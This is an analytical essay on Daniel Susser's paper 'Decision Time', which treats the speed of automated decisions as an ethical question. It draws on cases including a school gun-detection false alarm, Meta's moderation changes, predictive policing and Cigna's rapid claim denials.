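# Daniel Susser's "Decision Time": the ethics of speed in automated decisions

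## Why the speed of an automated decision is an ethical question

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or largely determine, judgments about people or their conduct. Lenders use it to grant or refuse credit, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and social media companies to remove posts. Software usually produces these judgments much faster than people could. In *Decision Time* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Susser argued that this speed is itself an ethical matter. Checks on the software's data and accuracy can miss the moral consequences of choosing how fast, when and how often it is used to judge people.

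An incident at a Maryland school shows such a choice in practice. On the evening of October 20, 2025, the student Taki Allen was sitting with teammates at Kenwood High School, holding a bag of chips. Omnilert, a weapons detection system that runs on the school district's security cameras, flagged a possible gun. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 three safety officials had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal nevertheless reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, by then responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Armed police handcuffed and searched Allen, Tsui and Sottile reported for CNN in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*.

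Much of the argument afterwards concerned bias. The Baltimore Banner reported that November that Maryland's inspector general for education had found none, and had traced the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. The grandfather of Allen, who is Black, still believes that race played a part and doubts that the principal would have called the police on white students. But the inspector general's findings also point to a problem with the order of events. Fifteen people received the alert, and the principal, who was enlarging the video on a phone, did not notice the cancellation that followed. If the district had held back the principal's copy until the reviewers finished, the wait would have been about two minutes and there would have been nothing to report. In a real shooting, those two minutes could cost lives. Fewer than 1% of the system's thousands of alerts have required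 a call to the police, which strengthens the case for waiting, but someone still has to decide which risk to take.

### The thesis and its limits

In "Decision Time", written three years before the Kenwood incident, Susser argues that a faster process may be better or worse than the slower one it replaces, and he sets out to supply concepts for working out which. "I am not arguing that speed is bad," he writes, "at least not always." He rejects the assumption that speed is either a morally neutral technical matter or good by definition, an assumption he finds unspoken in many discussions of technology and openly celebrated in Silicon Valley. The paper is conceptual and reports no data of its own, so its examples can show how speed might do harm but not how often it does.

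Susser simplifies by generally using "speed" and "efficiency" together, though he grants in a footnote that the two concepts are distinct. The pairing is natural in computing, where an efficient program finishes sooner and uses fewer resources. But a public benefits office that doubles its staff will answer applicants sooner and at greater expense, so it gains speed while losing efficiency in the computing sense. An objection to cutting caseworkers is therefore not necessarily an objection to quick decisions, and it helps to ask of any example whether speed or efficiency is causing the harm.

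The paper appeared in June 2022 at the fifth ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Seoul. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, runs the conference, and researchers from law, philosophy and the social sciences also take part. Susser was then at Penn State, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Daniel Susser* profile from those years describes him as a philosopher by training. He is now an associate professor of information science at Cornell, according to CNY Corridor's *Daniel Susser* profile. His publications listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, include work on online manipulation, predictive policing and the role of humans in automated decisions.

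Before Susser's paper, the debate was mostly about the inputs and outputs of automated decisions. Researchers asked what data a system collects, whether collecting it violates anyone's privacy, and whether the results are accurate and treat people fairly. Some scholars had also considered time, examining how systems that learn from records of past injustice can compound it over the years, and critics of predictive policing had objected to its logic of acting in advance. Susser builds on this work but finds it relatively abstract, and he wants something closer to the practical questions that designers and regulators face. He presents the paper as a first step and hopes others will explore the subject further.

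### Two premises about judgment

Susser starts by observing that human activity unfolds over time. A camera can establish in an instant that a driver is speeding, because a moment above the limit is enough for a ticket. But a teacher's influence on students builds over months or years, so a snapshot can't show it. He thinks most conduct that people want to evaluate is more like teaching than speeding, so judging it takes time.

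The speed of an automated decision becomes a problem when a system judges someone before the relevant conduct has happened, or before its meaning has become clear. Fast calculation alone does not cause this, since a lender's software can compute a credit score in milliseconds and still take ten years of repayments into account. Nor can a faster processor supply information that does not yet exist. A system may use a forecast instead, but judging someone on what they will probably do is different from judging them on what they did.

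The other premise is that judgment is a social practice as well as a way of finding the truth. A bank evaluates borrowers to decide how much to lend and on what terms, just as an insurer evaluates applicants to decide whom to cover and at what price. People therefore expect whoever makes these judgments to be deliberate, impartial and accountable, as well as correct. Susser argues that a change of speed can affect whether decisions meet those expectations. This can happen even when the verdict is right. If a tribunal correctly rejected an appeal in half a second, the appellant would have good reason to doubt that anyone had considered it.

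The argument depends more on the social premise than on the point about unfolding conduct. If early judgments contain more errors, someone who cares only about outputs could measure the error rate at several delays and pick the best delay. Speed would then matter only as a cause of inaccuracy. That reply fails if judgments must also be open to challenge or teach people something about how to behave, because error rates don't measure either.

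Susser needs to show only that a choice of speed shifts the balance among things that have value, such as accountability and fairness. If it does, whoever sets the speed has made an ethical choice, knowingly or not. Susser can therefore accept a sceptic's objection that speed has no value in itself and is merely one of many things that affect accountability and fairness.

### Temporal norms

Societies already hold views about how long certain judgments should take. A temporal norm is a shared expectation about how fast, when or how often people should do something. Susser explains the idea by comparing American courts and legislatures.

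The US Constitution guarantees criminal defendants a speedy trial. This right limits how long courts can take, even when a case is complex and a wrong verdict would do great harm, and even when the limit keeps relevant information out. It protects the defendant, who may be in jail awaiting the verdict, and the public, which pays for the trial. Legislatures, by contrast, are expected to move slowly. The procedures of the US Senate slow down lawmakers in a hurry, and people are suspicious of laws that pass too fast. Susser cites the Authorization for Use of Military Force as an exception. Congress passed it within days of the September 11 attacks, and more than two decades later, when he was writing, it still let presidents take military action abroad almost without restriction.

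The value of a gain in speed therefore depends on the institution's norms and purposes. Software that helps lawyers search case documents faster serves a norm the courts already have, and Susser considers it an improvement, all else equal. But software that hurried bills through the Senate would work against the purpose of the Senate's procedures.

The right to a speedy trial limits delay, but it doesn't require the fastest possible trial. A murder trial that ended after ten minutes would seem about as unjust to most people as one that lasted ten years. Many norms about timing probably have limits at both ends like this, so a technology that speeds up a process can help meet such a norm at first and later violate it by making the process too fast.

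An existing norm is not necessarily a good one. Susser says that some existing expectations about speed may be unjust and that automation could improve on them. He thinks that deciding whether it does requires further analysis and, in many cases, public debate. The concept is therefore much more useful for noticing what a new system has changed than for deciding whether to welcome the change.

### Who sets the pace

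The idea that pace matters politically is older than the ethics of computing, and Susser takes it from social theory, in a survey he calls brief and selective. He draws on the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's idea of social acceleration, which has three parts. Technology speeds up communication, transport and production. Social change speeds up too, so attitudes, relationships and ways of life go out of date sooner. The pace of daily life also rises as people fit more activities into the same hours. Rosa thinks this has serious effects on individuals, who lose track of their long-term priorities, and on governments, which face more decisions with less time to deliberate.

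As Susser reads him, the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that the faster pace of life shifts power from the other branches of government to the executive. Liberal democracies designed their legislatures to be slow and to look ahead, and they associate the executive with quick action. As life speeds up, people worry less about planning for the future and more about managing the moment, which executives are supposed to be good at.

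Elizabeth Cohen, a political scientist, focuses on the individual citizen. People need time for almost everything, their time is finite, and a right is worth little to someone who has no time to use it. States also use time to ration things. They hold elections at regular intervals, set deadlines for prosecuting crimes, and impose waiting periods on people who seek abortions. Cohen considers how a state treats people's time a question of justice. Of the three writers, she is the most useful for studying automated decisions, because identifiable people made the rules she describes and could change them. Rosa and Scheuerman describe whole societies, and we can't conclude from a general trend toward haste that any particular decision is made too soon.

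Susser concludes that people largely control the temporal effects of their technologies. If technology simply dictated the pace, nobody would be responsible for it, and the ethics of speed would matter less. Susser finds something close to that view in Robert Hassan, who writes of a "network time" that people must inhabit because they rely on information technology. The sociologist Judy Wajcman, with whom Susser sides, rejects it. She investigates why people report being short of time although, on average, they have more leisure than ever. She argues that people build the demand for speed into their machines as much as the machines impose it on them.

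That conclusion probably fits a public agency better than a private firm. A lender that took a week over each application might soon have no applicants, even if its managers valued careful judgment. Competition does not make speed inevitable, but the effective choice may sometimes belong to a regulator who can bind every lender at once.

### Slowness by design

Engineers have deliberately built delays into computer systems. Four years before Susser's paper, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, and Jonathan Frankle, then a doctoral candidate in computer science at MIT, named and defended the practice in *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018). Their leading example is IEX, a stock exchange that delays all electronic trades by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable, coiled in a metal box the size of a shoebox. IEX uses the delay to counter high-frequency traders,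 who rely on extreme speed, and says it makes the market fairer. High-frequency traders, in turn, accuse IEX of unfairness.

More familiar examples include Bitcoin, which requires participants to solve difficult and otherwise useless mathematical problems, and the iPhone, which locks out anyone who mistypes the passcode, for longer after each mistake. Ohm and Frankle explain that such systems solve two problems at once. IEX has the basic problem of running an electronic market and the enhanced problem of running a fair one. The coil of cable looks wasteful to an engineer who considers only the basic problem. Ohm and Frankle want regulators to study these designs and impose them where important values need protection.

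Susser places his paper alongside this work and alongside calls for more "friction" in the design of user interfaces. He is more cautious, offering ways of weighing speed without recommending slowness as a technique. His examples support only part of what he says. They are good evidence that faster is not always better, but weaker evidence that slowing down improves judgments of people, because nobody deliberates during IEX's 350 microseconds. The coil works by removing an advantage, and the iPhone's lockout works by limiting how fast someone can guess. A delay in judging a person usually helps only if something happens during it, such as a fuller record coming in or an official looking at the evidence. The reviewers at Kenwood used their two minutes well, but the alert had already gone to the principal before they finished.

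Susser uses four features of decision speed to describe how a system handles time: duration, timing, frequency and lived time. He then describes what a change of speed does to the values at stake in terms of disruption, re-calibration, displacement and temporal fairness. He considers neither list complete.

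## Four ways speed changes a judgment

Duration, timing, frequency and lived time are hard to separate in practice. A system that judges faster can also step in earlier and judge more often, and people notice the difference. Susser still discusses them separately, which helps because a good objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

### Duration

Duration is the time it takes to reach a judgment. It depends partly on how much information there is and how quickly the decision-maker can get through it. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, turns the answers to a long questionnaire into a risk score instantly.

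Susser's main example of judging conduct that is still unfolding is content moderation, or deciding which posts a social media company should remove. He imagines a tweet that reads "You bastard! I'm gonna kill you!!" It might seem to be a threat to anyone who saw only that message. Later posts reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. Those posts did not exist when the tweet appeared, so even a perfect reader could not have consulted them. Real platforms face similar cases, such as the example in Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) of a user who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you", unaware that the words could break Facebook's rules on violence.

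Susser adds that nobody can know in advance where a conversation will go. A bitter exchange may end in an apology, and a platform that deletes the first hostile message may prevent that apology. This loss is very hard to measure, and an audit of errors would miss it because the deleted message may have broken a rule. Hostile exchanges can also get worse, and Susser offers no evidence about which happens more often.

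Susser concedes that waiting will not always help a moderator, because friends leave unsaid what they both already know. In those cases, the moderator would learn more from the friends' earlier messages than from waiting another day, though reading those messages would intrude on their privacy.

Software has become much better at reading context since Susser wrote. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and pick up slang and regional code words. But some Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Susser allowed that technical progress might solve some of these problems, but even a better model can't take into account replies that are written after it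 makes its decision.

The strongest objection is that harm spreads while a moderator waits. If the message is a real threat, the recipient remains in danger. A humiliating photograph may reach thousands of people in an hour, and they can't unsee it, whereas a platform can restore a joke it removed by mistake. Susser accepts that protecting people from abuse is a worthy goal and asks designers to weigh it against the harm that haste can do, but he doesn't say how long a moderator should wait.

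How long a platform should wait before judging a post probably depends on the material. No later message could make an image of child abuse acceptable, so a platform gains nothing by leaving it up. An hour's wait might be enough to clarify an ambiguous insult between two acquaintances. A platform can also limit how many people see a post while it waits for context. This contains the damage from a rumour and lets the conversation continue, but it does little for the target of a threat, who has already read it.

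### Timing

Timing is the point at which a system judges or intervenes. Ex ante enforcement stops a forbidden act before it takes effect, as a locked door does. Ex post enforcement responds afterwards, for example with a fine.

Prevention is older than computers, but with older methods someone usually decides in advance what to block, as when a building manager fits a lock and hands out the keys. Fast software can decide during the act. A bank's fraud detection program can halt a suspicious payment before the money moves, and a platform can check a post in the split second between the user's click and its appearance on other screens. As decision time approaches zero, institutions can therefore prevent conduct that they could once only punish. Susser fears that prevention may become the default because designers see speed as obviously good, even where nobody has decided that prevention is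 the better policy.

There is a serious case for preventing crime online. Susser cites the legal scholar Neal Katyal, who argues that computers make crimes easier to commit and that the law should cancel out this advantage. Most bank customers would also rather have a fraudulent payment stopped than wait for a refund.

Susser takes the case against from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, Zittrain (2008) examined devices that their makers can alter remotely, and worried that if such technology made rules almost impossible to break, it would lock in mistakes. The US government once sponsored a service to help Iranians get around their government's internet filter. The service also filtered out pornography by blocking every web address containing "ass", including usembassy.state.gov, the State Department's portal for its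 own embassies.

Zittrain also worried about government power. Enforcing a rule widely has traditionally required many people to cooperate, including police officers, landlords and bank staff. Some of them refuse, delay or talk to the press, which limits what a government can do. Software that enforces a rule automatically needs far fewer of them.

His remaining worry is about what the law professor Tim Wu calls "tolerated uses". A television company may have the right to make YouTube remove a clip of its programme, yet leave the clip up because it is good publicity. If software blocks the clip at upload, the company it is supposed to protect can't make that choice.

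Zittrain did not think these worries settled every case. He thought murder would be a good candidate for prevention by design, if that were possible. He also noted that traffic-light cameras may be fairer than police officers, since drivers can't get special treatment because of race or wealth, and that an accused driver can still go to court. And he saw that fast technology can encourage waiting, because a company that can easily recall harmful material has less reason to block doubtful material at the start.

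### Judging people before they act

Prevention raises a further problem when it targets people. Susser's *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption* (2021) discusses Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which police used to identify people at high risk of involvement in crime. Most people on the list had a criminal record, but 13% had never been charged with a violent crime. People could also be listed because they had been victims of crime or had associated with known offenders. Police visited some people on the list to warn them that they were under extra scrutiny.

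Susser argues that such a list freezes people in their pasts, since nothing they do now can change the history that made them suspects. He also argues that it denies them a moral presumption of innocence, which he takes to be broader than the rule used in court. He then presents the police with a dilemma. If they are sure what someone will do, they treat that person as a machine that cannot choose. If they are unsure but act anyway, they sacrifice that person's interests to benefit others.

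The second half of the dilemma is more convincing. A police force can believe someone has a one in twenty chance of committing a crime without thinking of them as a machine. But it still burdens the nineteen in twenty who would have done nothing. Airport security also burdens innocent people for the sake of others, but it burdens nearly every passenger. A list singles out a few people who may be doing nothing suspicious and gives them no way to clear themselves.

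A police chief might object that ignoring a useful prediction would be negligent. Susser replies that the predictions could go to social workers instead. The public would then pay for some unnecessary help when a prediction was wrong, whereas now the police visit someone unnecessarily. He admits that this would bring its own trade-offs. His proposal seems to work well when the risk is months away, but poorly when the police expect a shooting tonight.

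It is also unclear how much of this problem comes from speed. Andrejevic, Dencik and Treré (2020) argue in *From pre-emption to slowness* that pre-emption resembles stasis more than acceleration, because it uses records of the past to stop the future from unfolding. Policing practice supports their argument. Chicago updated its list frequently but not in real time, and the makers of PredPol, a program that directs patrols to likely crime scenes, aimed to forecast the next 10 to 12 hours. A much slower computer could have done either job. Susser's claim that decision time approaches zero fits payment checks and content filters better than it fits police lists.

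### Meta's decision to wait

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped scanning automatically for less severe violations and began waiting for users to report them, a move in the opposite direction from the one Susser feared. It kept scanning for the most serious material, including terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. EFF, a digital rights group, said that relying less on automated flagging and adding staff to review appeals were good measures in theory, but it condemned any policy change meant to allow hate toward vulnerable groups.

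Meta's enforcement mistakes soon fell by half, while violent content, bullying and harassment rose on Facebook, as Engadget reported in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By August, Meta had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). In the same report, Meta attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes. This is unusually direct evidence of the trade-off, because the company itself drew the connection. The fall in mistakes does not show that Meta's judgment improved, however, because a platform that removes fewer posts will usually remove fewer by mistake.

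The longer-term effect on hate speech is harder to establish. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. But Meta loosened its hate speech rules when it changed its enforcement, so the increase may come partly from what it now permits and partly from how long it waits to act.

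Bullying is "highly personal by nature", according to Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* page, so it is difficult for software to find. User reports help because the target often knows whether a remark was a joke. But a system that relies on these reports requires the target or a bystander to see the abuse first.

Meta has since brought back some of the automation. In late 2025 it adjusted its proactive detection, and violent content on Facebook fell from about 0.19–0.20% of views to 0.15–0.16%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Over the same period, views of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% after Meta used large language models "to close enforcement gaps". About 91% of Meta's enforcement actions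 on Facebook were correct.

In March 2026 Meta announced a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", but only where the technology consistently beats its existing systems. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June, and that this share was due to grow by the end of the year. Harrison Dupré wrote that in November Meta said its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

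Software can also review a post hours after a user reports it, so more automation does not necessarily mean more prevention. In its March announcement, Meta (2026) still described its proactive enforcement as focused on illegal and severe content, though its use of language models against nudity suggests that it is searching more actively again. Susser predicted only that prevention might become the default if designers gave timing no thought, and Meta clearly did consider it. Meta's record shows that a company with very fast tools can choose to wait, though it may not keep waiting once the tools improve.

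### Frequency

Frequency is how often a system judges a person or activity. Its effect depends on the purpose of the judgment, and Susser distinguishes two purposes. Detecting infringement means finding out whether someone has broken a rule, usually at a particular moment, as a speed camera does. Assessment means placing someone in a category or on a scale, usually with evidence gathered over time, as when a lender uses years of payments to decide how far to trust a borrower.

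Susser compares detecting infringement to a tripwire. An ankle monitor that checks its location more often will alert the authorities sooner when the wearer leaves home, and he says that more frequent checks simply make such a device more precise. This is true only if the device is reliable. If each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, someone checked once a month has a 1% chance of a false alarm that month, while someone checked daily has about a 26% chance of at least one.

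Susser thinks frequency affects assessment more, because it changes the kind of judgment being made. Someone who assesses a person occasionally has to consider a long stretch of behaviour together, while a system that receives new data all day can react to each item, so assessment starts to work like a tripwire. People then have less time to notice that they are going wrong and fewer chances to make up for it. His extreme example is China's social credit system, where he says a single misstep such as jaywalking can bring an immediate penalty. He thinks the scoring that people face elsewhere is no different in principle.

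To test this with invented numbers, suppose someone behaves well for a month, then badly on one day of the next 30. Three rules would treat that person as follows.

| Rule | How often it runs | Evidence it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly average, 90% needed to pass | Once, on day 30 | Last 30 days | Pass, at 96.7% |
| Rolling average, 90% needed to pass | Every day | Last 30 days | Pass every day, never below 96.7% |
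| Daily pass or fail, with an instant sanction | Every day | That day only | Sanction on the bad day |

The rolling average and the daily rule both run every day, thirty times as often as the monthly average. The rolling average treats the person no worse than the monthly one does, but the daily rule punishes them for one bad day. The harm therefore comes from the short window of evidence and the instant sanction, not from how often the rule runs. Frequency only makes the harsh rule possible, since few institutions could afford to send a human inspector every day.

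Frequent assessment can even help the person being assessed. A borrower who has just paid off a large debt benefits from a score that updates the next day, because the old debt could count against them for months under an annual score.

Facebook's penalty system shows that a platform can check every post without punishing each violation severely. In 2023 Meta moved its more severe penalties to a user's seventh strike (recorded violation) because it had found that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. Designers can leave room for mistakes by judging behavior over a longer period or delaying the sanction, though Susser is right that constant data makes it tempting to react to everything.

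### Lived time

Lived time is how people experience the speed of the decisions made about them. Susser says he "can only speculate" about it and offers his remarks as prompts for further thought. He begins with the feeling that constant assessment is creepy. People report talking about a product and seeing an advertisement for it moments later, and many conclude that their phones are listening. There is little evidence that they are, but Susser thinks the unease may still be an early sign that companies are violating expectations of privacy. That seems possible, though a feeling based on a false belief is weak evidence of a real wrong.

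His argument about learning is stronger. Institutions often judge people partly to influence what they do next. Borrowers learn from a credit score which habits lenders reward, and users should learn from a removed post what a community will not accept. People need time to take in these lessons and to question a judgment they think is wrong.

Meta has some evidence on this. It lets users erase a first strike by completing a short course on the rule they broke, unless the violation was among the most serious. Meta reported that the scheme removed more than two million strikes during three months of 2025, and that nearly half of those who responded said they hadn't known the rule. It also reported that users who erased a strike this way became less likely to break the same rule again. People who choose to finish a course may be more cooperative to begin with, so the course may not explain all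 of the improvement. The scheme gave users an explanation and a second chance, but the original decisions may still have been instant.

The main objection is that people understand and contest a decision after it has been made, so a fast decision need not shorten the time they have to respond. It may give them more time, since an applicant who hears today that a lender has refused a loan can start an appeal tomorrow. Fast software can also help with the appeal. Meta's AI support assistant usually responds in under five seconds, and the company says it makes it easier for users to see why a post was removed and how to appeal. Susser's worry applies most clearly when a penalty takes effect immediately, or when decisions come so often that nobody could examine them all.

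But a quick reply is not much use if nobody with authority considers the complaint. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's software was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. Meta had said in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both claims may be true if users give up or get stuck before their cases reach a person. The problem would then be that the appeals process is hard to get through, which a slower first decision would not fix.

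Susser also thinks that speed may affect legitimacy, meaning roughly whether people will voluntarily accept decisions. He mentions several views of what makes an automated decision legitimate. John Danaher stresses that people must be able to understand its logic, Reuben Binns that it must meet standards of public reason, and Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer that people must be able to contest it. Susser claims that speed puts all of these conditions in doubt. That claim is too broad, because a decision reached in a millisecond can still rest on reasons that everyone could accept, and being slow doesn't guarantee that a decision can be understood. Speed is a more plausible threat to contestation, because people have limited time for appeals.

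### Telling a computer to wait

A sceptic can answer the whole argument by saying that programmers can always make a fast computer wait. They can have it hold a decision for a day, average a month of behaviour or postpone a penalty until after an appeal. On this view, Susser's complaint is about bad policies rather than the speed of the machine.

Susser accepts the premise and concludes that designers must choose the pace and answer for it. When only people moderated posts, nobody could read every message before it appeared, so platforms had to respond afterwards and didn't need to justify the delay. Fast software removes that limit, and Susser expects designers to drift toward the fastest option unless they have a definite reason not to. In January 2025, Meta could have kept scanning for lesser violations but chose to wait for reports, which makes it responsible for both the mistakes it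 avoided and the additional violent posts that people saw.

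## Four effects of speed, and what real systems show

A designer who changes the pace of a decision may also change what an institution protects and who suffers from its mistakes. Susser sorts these changes into disruption, re-calibration, displacement and temporal fairness. He illustrates them with real systems, some of which now have a much longer public record than when he wrote.

### Disruption

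Disruption replaces an existing temporal norm with a new one. In Susser's example, borrowers could once reasonably expect their credit scores to change about once a month, rising if they had paid their bills and falling if they hadn't. Now, he writes, credit bureaus adjust scores constantly, using countless sources of digital tracking, which makes a score harder to understand or dispute. The monthly schedule probably did help, because someone whose score fell in March could look back at February's bills, whereas a score that changes every day may have dozens of possible causes.

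Susser relies here on legal scholars, chiefly Frank Pasquale, and gives no figures for how often scores change or how many borrowers dispute them. He also doesn't separate the effects of more frequent updates from those of new kinds of data. If each lender reported only once a month but on different days, a borrower's score could change daily without any new surveillance. If a bureau started using people's shopping habits but kept to the old norm of monthly updates, its scores would still be harder to understand. The unfamiliar data may therefore do more than the speed to make scores hard to contest.

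Susser concedes that some old norms deserve disruption. The monthly cycle harms some people, such as a borrower who needs a mortgage next week but must wait a month for a bank's mistake to be corrected.

The reason a norm exists also matters. The right to a speedy trial was designed to protect defendants, but the monthly score looks more like a by-product of billing cycles, so a bureau that abandons it has less to justify. The bureau could make up for what borrowers lose by giving them a dated list of the events that changed their score.

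### Re-calibration

Re-calibration changes the balance between competing values. More deliberation generally produces more accurate decisions, but a decision that comes too late may be useless, so institutions have to choose how much error to accept. Food safety regulators decide how long to spend at each factory, and doctors decide how long to spend with each patient. Susser worries that automation can unintentionally upset this balance.

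In Indiana the change was intentional. Virginia Eubanks, whose research Susser uses, studied the state's attempt to automate enrolment in its welfare programmes. Helping applicants through a complicated bureaucracy had taken caseworkers a long time. The state then introduced a digital system from IBM and divided the work into separate tasks, so caseworkers no longer had continuing relationships with their clients. Response time was a key performance measure in the call centres, but the accuracy of decisions was not. Eubanks found that efforts to speed up decisions gave call-centre workers an incentive to close cases prematurely.

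The Indiana case is good evidence about what the state chose to reward, but weaker evidence about the effects of fast computers. People closed those cases, and a manager could have given them the same incentive with paper files. Applicants also lost a caseworker who knew them, which would have hurt them at any speed. Susser gives no error rates from before and after the change, so his account can't establish how much accuracy Indiana lost. It does explain how officials could overlook the loss, because a wrongly closed case looks like a success when an office measures processing time but not errors.

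### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. Software compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. Cigna pays if the two match and otherwise sends the claim to a company doctor. Former employees said these doctors signed off on denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

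At that rate, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours, and the 121,000 claims that the busiest doctor denied in two months would take about 40. The 1.2-second average could come from a doctor spending a minute on a batch of 50 rather than looking at each claim for 1.2 seconds. One former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second per claim, and nobody could read a patient's records at either speed.

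Cigna (2023) accused the media of misrepresenting a process that speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer reply, Cigna said it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the review happens after treatment, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims involved. If that percentage held during the two months in question, the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6% of about five million claims, and Cigna paid about 4.7 million without delay. Doctors and patients benefit from that speed, but prompt payment of the matching claims is not evidence that anyone reviewed the rest carefully.

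Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over PxDx. It said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

PxDx sometimes denied claims that Cigna would previously have paid without review. Rejecting a claim could cost the company a few hundred dollars in staff time, so paying small claims without looking at them had often been cheaper. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system. It added the test to the PxDx list after its officials estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

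In that case, fast denials replaced automatic payment. Susser describes re-calibration mainly as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but here speed made it worthwhile for the company to review claims it had not reviewed before. Some of the new denials may have been correct, since paying every claim includes paying for useless tests.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge, Dale Drozd, allowed claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to go ahead (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The plaintiffs' health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. Drozd rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan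 terms that entitled them to the money.

The court decided only whether the plaintiffs had a plausible case, not whether their allegations were true. Its ruling was based on who made the decision rather than how long it took. The time is still relevant evidence, because a shorter time makes it harder to believe that a doctor decided anything.

The case was still in its evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed one plaintiff and left two. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs' brief on whether they can represent everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

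### Displacement

Displacement moves a burden from one part of a decision process to another, where it is harder to see. Susser thinks this often happens in content moderation. Social media companies automated the removal of posts and for some time accepted the errors as a consequence of working at such a scale. Users then demanded a way to contest removals, and the companies had to build slow, complicated appeals systems. Anyone who looked only at the first stage would have overestimated how much automation reduced the burden.

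As an invented example, suppose a firm's reviewers check 10,000 posts before removing them, spending one minute on each, or about 167 hours in total. The firm then switches to software that removes all 10,000 instantly, 800 of them wrongly, and its staff spend eight minutes on each appeal.

| Appeals | Hours spent on appeals | Hours saved | Minimum number of uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
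| 100 | 13 | 153 | 700 |
| 500 | 67 | 100 | 300 |
| 800 | 107 | 60 | 0 |
| 1,250 | 167 | 0 | 0 |

The firm saves no time if it receives 1,250 appeals. If it receives 500, it saves 100 hours, but at least 300 people, assuming one post each, are left with errors that nobody corrects. That number would be higher if some appeals failed or came from people who had broken the rules. The firm saves more time when fewer people appeal, so it has little reason to make appealing easy. The table leaves out the mistakes human reviewers would have made, which might include some of the same 800.

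Susser's examples concern problems that come back to the organisation as appeals, audits and public relations disasters. Many problems seem never to come back to Cigna, which estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would go unchallenged. The appeal rate may be even lower across the industry. PBS News Hour cited federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021.

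These figures don't show how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong. In a later report, ProPublica cited a congressional committee chair's figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover older Americans. Patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. We can't assume the same success rate for PxDx, which deals with bills for treatment already given. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal.

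One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Van Terheyden, himself a doctor, suspected that few patients pushed as hard.

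Cigna describes an easier route, in which the patient's doctor resubmits the claim with an updated diagnosis code and the software pays it. It also says that doctors in its network should not bill patients for a PxDx denial. When they follow that rule, the doctor's practice bears the cost of a wrong denial instead of the patient.

Faster work can shift burdens onto other people even when the error rate does not rise. Suppose a team of programmers starts using AI and proposes twice as many code changes, and the share that the team later has to reverse stays the same. The team then has twice as many changes to reverse. Unless software takes over some of the checking, colleagues also have twice as many proposals to review, and the reversal rate does not measure that extra work. The team can withdraw bad code and rewrite it, but it is harder to undo the harm to a patient who has already paid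 a wrongly denied bill.

### Temporal fairness

Temporal fairness concerns how the burdens and benefits of decision speed are divided among the people being judged. Susser points out that if a system improves with use, the people it judges first will suffer more of its errors. He also worries that some people may get quick automated decisions while others get slow human attention.

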